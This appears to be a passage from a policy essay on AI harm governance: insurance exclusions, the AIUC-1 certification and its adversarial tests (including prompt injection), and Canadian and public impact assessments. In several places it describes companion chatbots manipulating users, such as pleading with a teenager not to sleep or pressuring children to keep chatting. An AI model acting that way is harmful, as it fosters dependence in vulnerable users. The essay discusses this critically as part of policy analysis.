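Companies can often go without insurance, but Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that it is often a condition of doing business. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the insurer that helped fund AVERI, where several co-authors work.

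### Pricing a risk that nobody can estimate

The *pure premium* is what an insurer must charge to cover its average claims, before expenses and profit:

pure premium = expected claims per year × average loss

If a company has a 2% chance each year of a $500,000 loss, the pure premium is 0.02 × $500,000 = $10,000. Now suppose the insurer knows only that the chance is between 0.1% and 10%, and charges $10,000 anyway.

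| True yearly chance of a claim | Pure premium | Insurer's average result per policy at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $500 | Gains $9,500 |
| 2% | $10,000 | Breaks even |
| 10% | $50,000 | Loses $40,000 |

The companies may know more about their own risk than the insurer does. Those with a risk near 0.1% will find $10,000 expensive and go without, while those near 10% will be glad to pay it, so the insurer ends up with mostly high-risk customers. If it charges $50,000 to be safe, even fewer careful companies will buy.

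Tests can narrow the range. Trout and colleagues suggest simulating ordinary use to estimate how often a system fails, and attacking it to see how large the losses could be. This could work for a customer-service agent that invents refund policies, because an insurer can count the false answers and look up what similar mistakes by human staff have cost. For emotional dependence, the insurer would not know what to count as a claim or what one might cost. A court ruling could also change the number and cost of claims for every companion app at once.

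Insurers also face the risk that many customers will claim at once. An insurer that covers 1,000 companies, each with a 2% annual chance of a $500,000 loss, should expect to pay about $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will rarely reach $20 million. But Trout and colleagues report that three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. If all 1,000 companies rely on the same model, and the 2% is the chance that it fails and causes every company's loss, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $500 million in a year when the model fails. That is equal to 50 years of expected claims.

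Insurers have also had to pay for a harm they had not priced. Decades of old liability policies turned out to cover illnesses caused by asbestos in American companies' products, and the insurers paid tens of billions of dollars. It is therefore sensible for an insurer to exclude a harm that nobody can estimate, even if that leaves everyone else exposed to the loss.

### What insurers now exclude

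Many liability policies do not mention AI, so they may cover AI-related claims by default. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for American insurers and is unrelated to the ISO behind ISO/IEC 42001, introduced forms that let insurers exclude such claims. One form removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reproduces the definition of generative AI, which includes any system that is trained on data and can create content such as text, images or code. A companion chatbot clearly meets that definition. If its maker's general liability policy contained this exclusion and a family sued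 over a child's death, the insurer would probably pay nothing.

Trout and colleagues add that W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have also filed exclusions, and that state regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms, though insurers do not necessarily use the forms that are approved. In July, Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Carrier Management (2026) that nobody yet knew how broad each insurer's exclusions would be, though McMullin expected insurers to adopt them quickly. In September, most insurers' wording still did not mention AI, according to a think-tank report that Rosanes (2026) covers in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, as Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*.

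Insurance policies that don't mention AI and policies that exclude it can both lead to disputes. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by arranging cover, but his concern is reasonable. If an employee uses a chatbot to draft an email that libels a competitor, it is not obvious whether the libel arose from the AI or from the employee.

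Some insurers sell policies written for AI, although the law firm Fenwick finds that exclusions for AI are more common. Trout and colleagues describe add-ons to existing policies and separate policies that pay up to $50 million. These products cover losses from false answers, leaked data, copyright infringement and damage to a company's reputation. The largest business users would need ten to a hundred times as much cover.

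An insurer that excludes AI also gives up its influence over how a company uses it, since it has no reason to inspect a risk it will never pay for. The company then bears the whole loss, which might make it more careful, but only up to the amount it can pay. Character.AI's bankruptcy auction brought in a little over $32 million. A company worth that much would lose the same amount in a $50 million judgment as in a $500 million one. Economists call such a company *judgment-proof*. An insurer with more money at stake would have a reason to care about the difference between the two judgments.

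### A certificate for AI agents

In 2025 AIUC, which also sells insurance, launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents with 51 requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Limebear explains in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* how a company gets certified. The company first fixes the gaps found in an initial review. AIUC then runs adversarial tests on the working agent, and an outside auditor examines the evidence and decides whether to certify. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, a certified voice-AI company that helped write the requirements for voice agents.

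The tests check for *hallucinations* (confident false statements), leaks of private data, harmful answers, and actions the agent has no permission to take. They also cover *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read. ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests. KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 for one of its own internal tools. The requirements depend on what an agent can do, so more tests do not by themselves mean a stricter examination.

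AIUC repeats its tests every quarter and the auditor repeats the full audit every year, which suits software that changes from month to month. AIUC-1 is also more specific than ISO/IEC 42001, which does not mention hallucinations. Trout and colleagues explain that AIUC-1 calls for safeguards against them, such as citations that users can check, and that an agent must pass the tests to get the certificate.

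On 19 October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, announced they would pair AIUC-1 with SOC 2 (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accountant assesses a company's controls over its information systems, using criteria the AICPA is now revising (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). A bank could learn from the SOC 2 report whether a supplier protects its servers, and from the AIUC-1 certificate whether anyone managed to trick the supplier's AI agent into revealing account details.

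The two partners present the pairing as a comprehensive review of business risk, but the requirements on society cover only cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse. According to Limebear, the standard requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI but has no requirement on dependence or loneliness. The standard also leaves out the developers that supply the underlying models. A companion chatbot could presumably keep its data secure, avoid offensive language, pass every quarterly test and still plead with a 16-year-old not to go to bed.

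*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security executive Lenny Zeltser, describes weaknesses in the certificate even within its scope. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so a company decides which of its products to put forward. The company also chooses its own auditor, and it can meet some of the requirements that call for judgement with documents alone. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this arrangement to the one before the 2008 financial crisis, when credit-rating agencies took fees from the companies they rated.

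AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This distinguishes AIUC from the rating agencies and gives it a reason to test thoroughly, though only for harms that its policies cover.

### Conditions set by buyers

A buyer can refuse to deal with a supplier that lacks a certificate, and pressure from buyers made certification important for makers of electrical goods. In 1894, American property insurers worried about fires founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test electrical equipment. No general law required manufacturers to get the UL mark, but Trout and colleagues describe how retailers and wholesale buyers came to look for it, so manufacturers without it had trouble selling their products. Building codes later began to require certified parts. Similarly, Zeltser sees demand from buyers as the clearest reason for a company to get AIUC-1 certification.

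Governments are large buyers and can use contracts to impose standards that no legislature has passed for the whole market. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It also called for contracts that make the supplier pay for removing a model if the agency ends the contract because the model does not meet these requirements.

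People disagree strongly about what makes a chatbot biased, but the order shows that a buyer can write its own view into a contract without first settling that disagreement. If maintaining a separate model for the government is expensive, the developer might then apply the contract's terms to everyone's chatbot.

Purchasing conditions offer less protection when individuals choose products for themselves. A bank has staff who can read a SOC 2 report, but a teenager downloading a companion app does not. A school district could set terms for a chatbot it buys, but it has no contract with the maker of an app its pupils use at home.

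### Harm to people who are neither insured nor buying

Insurers and buyers mainly protect themselves. A company that buys an AI assistant for its staff will ask whether it leaks trade secrets. It has much less reason to ask whether using the assistant will lead staff to see less of their friends, the effect that Zhao and colleagues tested. Liability insurance can pay people outside the contract, but only if they have a valid claim. If nobody can sue over a small increase in loneliness, an insurer has no expected payouts for it to include in the premium.

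A public buyer can be an exception. A school board, for example, answers to parents and can refuse a product for their children's sake. Legislators can also change which harms count by giving people a new right to sue. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets people sue a company that collects their fingerprints or face scans without consent, and sets damages of at least $1,000. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the state's highest court ruled that plaintiffs do not have to prove any further injury. Insurers could then calculate the cost of a loss that had been too small and vague to sue over. Facebook later agreed to pay $650 million to settle claims over its face-recognition feature.

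A legislature could similarly award $1,000 to every child whom a chatbot pressures to keep chatting. It would first have to define "pressure", and so would define one part of a harm that had been undefined. Insurers might also refuse to cover the new claims, just as many excluded biometric data claims after the Illinois rulings.

Lawmakers can make insurance compulsory, as Congress did for nuclear reactors in 1957. Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that a mandate keeps premiums down because safe companies cannot drop out. Insurers would also have to pool their money to cover catastrophic losses, and could then fund safety research together without worrying that a competitor would benefit for free. Trout's 2025 article proposes a similar mandate for a few frontier developers, but it would focus on catastrophes and exclude routine risks.

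### Have insurers made other industries safer?

Trout finds agreement that insurers have sometimes reduced harm, but disagreement about how often and under what conditions. The Closed Claims Project pooled medical malpractice claims, and Trout and colleagues credit the resulting advice with helping to cut deaths sharply. Insurers also score American towns on their fire engines, training and water supply, and charge property owners less where the score is better.

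The history of UL is encouraging but harder to interpret. In 1996 UL published a standard for a circuit breaker that detects dangerous sparks, and the national electrical code required such breakers from 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell by roughly 27%, from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Insurers deserve some credit for founding UL, but they no longer fund it, and the code made the breakers compulsory.

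Trout also cites critics' examples. Insurers have charged too little to win customers, failed to work together, and encouraged policyholders to tick boxes or hide information. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, describes an especially harmful practice. After a data breach, insurers often send the company to a lawyer, who may tell the technical investigators not to write a report in case the victims' lawyers obtain it. This can save the insurer money, but it leaves others without a report they could have learned from.

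Insurers also may not be inspecting AI closely yet. Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their clients managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different questions, but the underwriters seem more confident than the businesses.

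Trout concludes that insurance has the most potential to reduce catastrophic accidents that injure outsiders, and much less potential to reduce small risks to a company's own customers, because customers who dislike a risky product can already buy from a competitor. That reasoning does not fit a companion app well, because a user who has become dependent on a chatbot is unlikely to leave it. The company therefore faces little pressure from that user, and none from its insurer unless the law creates a claim.

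## Who should decide what counts as harm?

Before the law can create a claim for someone who depends on a chatbot, somebody has to decide that dependence is a harm. People who write impact assessments make part of that decision, whether or not they mean to, because they choose which effects to study.

### How a harm becomes an impact

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), by Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, distinguishes harms, which people experience, from *impacts*, which assessors measure. An impact is a construct in that people must agree on what to measure, and what to compare it with, before they can say a project has an impact.

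Suppose a company wants to build a factory beside a river. An assessor estimates how much pollution the river would carry with and without the factory, and the difference is the impact. The harm might be a sick child, or a family that stops fishing there. Connecting the impact to the harm requires a chemist to show how the toxin moves through groundwater, a clinician to show what it does to the body, and a psychologist to show how exposed children learn. Regulators once permitted levels of lead that were later found to damage children's thinking and behaviour. An assessor who relied on those limits could have judged the impact acceptable even though it was harming children.

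Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a program to help decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. It predicted whether someone would report the child again and whether officials would put the child in foster care. Both predictions were about what neighbours and officials would do rather than abuse itself, so the program could miss abuse that nobody reported and repeat any prejudice in past reports.

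In 2018 Facebook commissioned an assessment of its effect on human rights in Myanmar, where critics accused it of a key role in a conflict that had driven 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The assessors worked from the rights listed in international declarations and noted, under the right to security, that Facebook might fail to remove accounts that incited violence. Metcalf and colleagues object that the report left out the refugee crisis and mentioned genocide only twice, both times when describing something helpful Facebook had done or could do. Facebook removed accounts linked to the army under pressure from the public as well as the report, but the company itself decided which findings to act on.

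Metcalf and colleagues argue that how people define impacts shapes who is accountable to whom, and vice versa. If the maker of a companion app answered only to investors, it might count cancelled subscriptions. A panel of parents might ask how many 14-year-olds were still chatting at 2 a.m. Once the company had to report that figure, the parents would have grounds to demand a change.

People usually identify the harm a system does by assessing it, but someone must then judge whether the assessors looked for the right things. That judgment is itself an assessment, which someone must check in turn. Metcalf and colleagues call this the *assessor's regress*. They think it ends only when a legitimate forum accepts the result, and they want engineers, regulators, researchers and the people affected to reach a consensus on what to measure. That consensus is hard to reach, since parents and app companies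 may never agree about dependence. A forum with the authority to decide, such as a court, can settle the dispute without persuading everyone.

### Who can challenge an assessment?

Bovens's definition of accountability has two parties, an actor and a forum. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, add the public, because somebody has to make the forum do its job. Under New York City's hiring law, for example, the state Comptroller found possible violations that the city department had missed.

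They also argue that how an assessment system connects these parties matters more than what the document must contain. People with a right of appeal can get a poor assessment sent back, but even a thorough one does little for people who cannot read it or make anyone respond to it.

In the United States, opponents of a factory that needs a federal permit can sue the agency that accepted the environmental assessment. They can argue that the assessors ignored an effect or measured it badly, or that the agency should have chosen a less harmful design. Suing the company would usually require proof of a more direct injury. Campaigners used lawsuits against agencies to object that polluting projects kept going to places where disadvantaged people lived. In 1994 President Clinton ordered agencies to consider this, so assessors had to study a harm that residents had long complained about.

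The example has limits. Federal environmental law requires agencies to study damage but not to choose the least damaging option. President Trump revoked the 1994 order in January 2025, and that May, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies' assessments.

People harmed by AI have no comparable route. To sue in a US federal court, they need *standing*, which means a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. *Taking Algorithms to Courts* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2023) describes Black video makers who accused YouTube of restricting their videos because of race. The court found no evidence of intentional discrimination, and YouTube had no duty to publish documents that might have shown how its software made the decisions.

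A right to see and contest an assessment would let affected people complain that it was missing or inadequate without first proving discrimination. This could help with harms that are too small or scattered for an ordinary lawsuit. But the Supreme Court has held that a "bare procedural violation" does not give someone standing, so claims based on this new right might fail in federal court. State courts can be more open to such claims, as Illinois's was in the fingerprint case.

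### Canada's questionnaire

Canada has required federal departments to assess automated decision systems since April 2019, and officials have revised the assessment's questions and scoring, as Kaye (2024) recounts in *AI Governance on the Ground*. The requirement applies to software that makes or supports an official decision about someone, such as whether to grant a visa. It does not apply to private companies, so it would not cover a companion app.

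The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire. Its 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points, cover matters such as the system's effect on people's rights and health and how easily someone could reverse a decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover precautions such as keeping records and consulting people. The percentage of risk points determines the system's level, and the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets duties for each level.

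| Level | Share of risk points | Who makes the final decision? | Outside experts who must review the system | Who must approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little impact) | 0–25% | Software may | None | No special approval |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | Software may | At least one | No special approval |
| III (high) | 51–75% | A human | At least one | The department's top official |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | A human | At least two | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

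From Level II upwards, departments must also tell people that they use an automated system. A department completes the questionnaire when it starts designing a system and again before launch, then publishes the result. Since 2023 it has also had to publish the experts' findings before launch, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

Small differences in the answers can change these duties. Suppose a system scores 90 risk points, or 53%, which puts it at Level III. If the department earns at least 62 of the 77 points for precautions, which meets the 80% threshold, the tool reduces the risk score by 15%, to 76.5 points, or 45%. The system then drops to Level II, and the software could make final decisions that a human would have had to make if the department had earned 61 points. Consultation accounts for only ten of the 77 points, so a department that consulted nobody could still qualify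 for the reduction.

The instructions are also a poor fit for undefined harms. They say that a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score, so not knowing about a risk counts as low risk. A department that never studied whether its software discourages people from claiming benefits could get a lower score than one that studied the problem and found some evidence that it does.

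Canadian federal departments choose their own expert reviewers and may pay them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) treats payment as a possible conflict of interest and warns departments against trading reviews with each other. It recommends including people from affected groups "where possible". A department can reject a reviewer's recommendations if it explains why, and can publish a summary instead of the full review.

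Agencies were slow to comply at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a newspaper report that the only assessment up to then had come from the Treasury Board itself. By August 2024, agencies had published 22 assessments, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

### What the assessment missed about visas

One of those assessments covers software that Canada's immigration department uses to sort applications for visitor visas. The software can find an applicant eligible, but only officers can refuse one, and they don't see the software's analysis. The department rated the system Level II and its effect on people's rights as "little to no impact".

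*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared this assessment with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about moving to Canada. Only nine of the assessment's 65 risk questions asked for a long answer, so it contained little about how the system worked in practice. It mentioned tests for bias, but many of the supporting materials were not public.

About 5% of the posts concerned visitor visas, and in many of these people tried to work out unwritten rules. One described a traveller whom an officer had refused for lack of money, although the traveller had 1,500 Canadian dollars for a four-hour layover in Canada. Others compared waiting times. A pregnant person due in November wanted their parents there for support but feared that a second refusal would count against them later. Das and colleagues argue that the assessment did not adequately capture waiting as a harm, even though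 the software's purpose is to sort the queue.

People who post on Reddit may be unusually frustrated, and nobody can tell from a post whether the software or an officer caused a delay. The study also doesn't compare decisions with those made before the assessment, so it cannot show whether the questionnaire made them fairer. In one case, the duty to explain does seem to have affected the design. When a reviewer suggested trying more complex models, the department kept its decision trees, which work through a series of simple questions, because they were easier to explain.

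Refused applicants can challenge the decision about their visa, but the directive gives them no way to contest the assessment. Canada's first public register of government AI, released in November 2025, has a similar gap. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) studied its 409 entries in *Bureaucratic Silences* and concluded that the register offered "visibility without contestability".

### Asking the public

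The simplest way to involve the public is to consult people before the system is final. San José, California, tested software that searched images of its streets for potholes and illegal dumping, but also for tents and lived-in vehicles. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* describes work with the city's privacy office on a process for community organisations to respond to the pilot and influence its scope. Someone who sleeps in a tent might reasonably expect its detection to lead to a visit from the police, even though an engineer might see it as just another object to detect.

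Citizens' juries consult fewer people in more depth. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two juries in Britain, each with 18 members of the public who met for five days. The jurors had to choose between AI systems that were more accurate and systems that could better explain their decisions. They preferred accuracy for medical uses, but for other uses, such as hiring, they valued explanations at least as much. Britain's data-protection regulator, which had helped set up the juries, likewise advised in its 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions that the right kind of explanation depends on the setting.

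In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults of mixed ages, incomes and regions what rules a chatbot should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the project. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements but cannot reply to them. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a list of principles, then trained one model on that list and another on a list Anthropic had written.

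The two lists overlapped by about half. The public's list put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on it showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and disability, than the model trained on the other list, and did about as well on language and mathematics. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on consideration for people with disabilities, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

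This method works by finding agreement, so it discards the disputes that leave some harms undefined. If half of the participants had thought a chatbot should never act as a romantic partner and the other half had thought adults should decide for themselves, neither view would have made the list. A jury can at least record how its members split and why.

Consultations, juries and votes usually happen once, before anyone knows how people will use the system. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz argue that mathematics cannot fix the boundary of a vague word like "safe", so they want developers to keep channels for feedback and dissent open throughout a system's life. An engineer at a companion app could use one channel to object to the app's pleading messages before release, and a parent could use another to object a year later. Such channels could reveal harms nobody foresaw, if someone has to answer the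 complaints.

### Does taking part change anything?

Whoever runs a public process can steer it. In the Anthropic trial, the researchers wrote the first statements, merged similar ones and decided how much agreement a principle needed. Metcalf and colleagues borrow the term *legal endogeneity* for the related danger that companies assessing themselves end up defining what it means to comply. A public body could instead write the questions and choose the participants, with the company appearing only as a witness.

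The participants may also differ from the people affected. Consultations attract people with spare time and strong opinions. Random selection helps, but Anthropic's sample had nobody under 18 or from outside the United States. How much this matters depends on the task. One person who lives in a van can point out a harm that the city's engineers missed, even if that person is not typical. But a panel that decides how much harm everyone else must accept needs a much better claim to represent them.

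Another fair objection is that these methods can be slow. A full US environmental impact statement took four and a half years on average in the 2010s, and a chatbot company may release several models in that time. There are lighter methods. Canada's guide, for example, suggests allowing one to three months for expert review. Governments could keep the slow methods for systems that are hard to withdraw once people rely on them.

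The most serious complaint is that the organisation can ignore what people tell it. Nothing obliged Anthropic to adopt any principle. A duty to reply in writing, like Meta's to its Oversight Board, would at least put the reasons for refusal on record. A right of appeal to someone who can halt the system would give people leverage, but it would also let opponents delay systems that most people want.

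### Should legislatures decide instead?

Some critics would have elected legislatures decide what counts as harm in disputed cases, because every adult citizen has a vote, whereas the groups at a consultation speak only for their members. A similar objection is that standards committees have no mandate to make value judgements. The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises this kind of objection to citizens' panels in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). She argues that giving a panel the power to decide requires everyone else to defer blindly to people they did not choose and cannot vote out. Lafont still sees a use for panels that inform public debate or contest official decisions.

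The argument for letting legislatures decide is strong for questions about how much harm is acceptable, because people who lose a vote in a legislature can campaign to reverse it. It is weaker for discovering harms. Legislators rarely use the systems they regulate as intensively as the people affected do, and the teenagers on companion apps mostly cannot vote. A legislature may also fail to act, as when Canada's bill to regulate high-impact AI in private companies died with the parliamentary session in January 2025. The Canadian government's questionnaire rests on a directive from ministers, not on a law that Parliament debated.

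California's legislature settled one disputed question in 2025 with SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that requires companies to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Research has not established that dependence begins at three hours, but voters can remove the legislators who chose that number, and a later legislature can change it.

The same law lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but only if they have suffered an "injury in fact". A teenager who has become slightly lonelier may not be able to show one. To cover that kind of harm, legislators could require companion-app companies to publish impact assessments and let a public advocate challenge them in state court on behalf of users who have no claim of their own.
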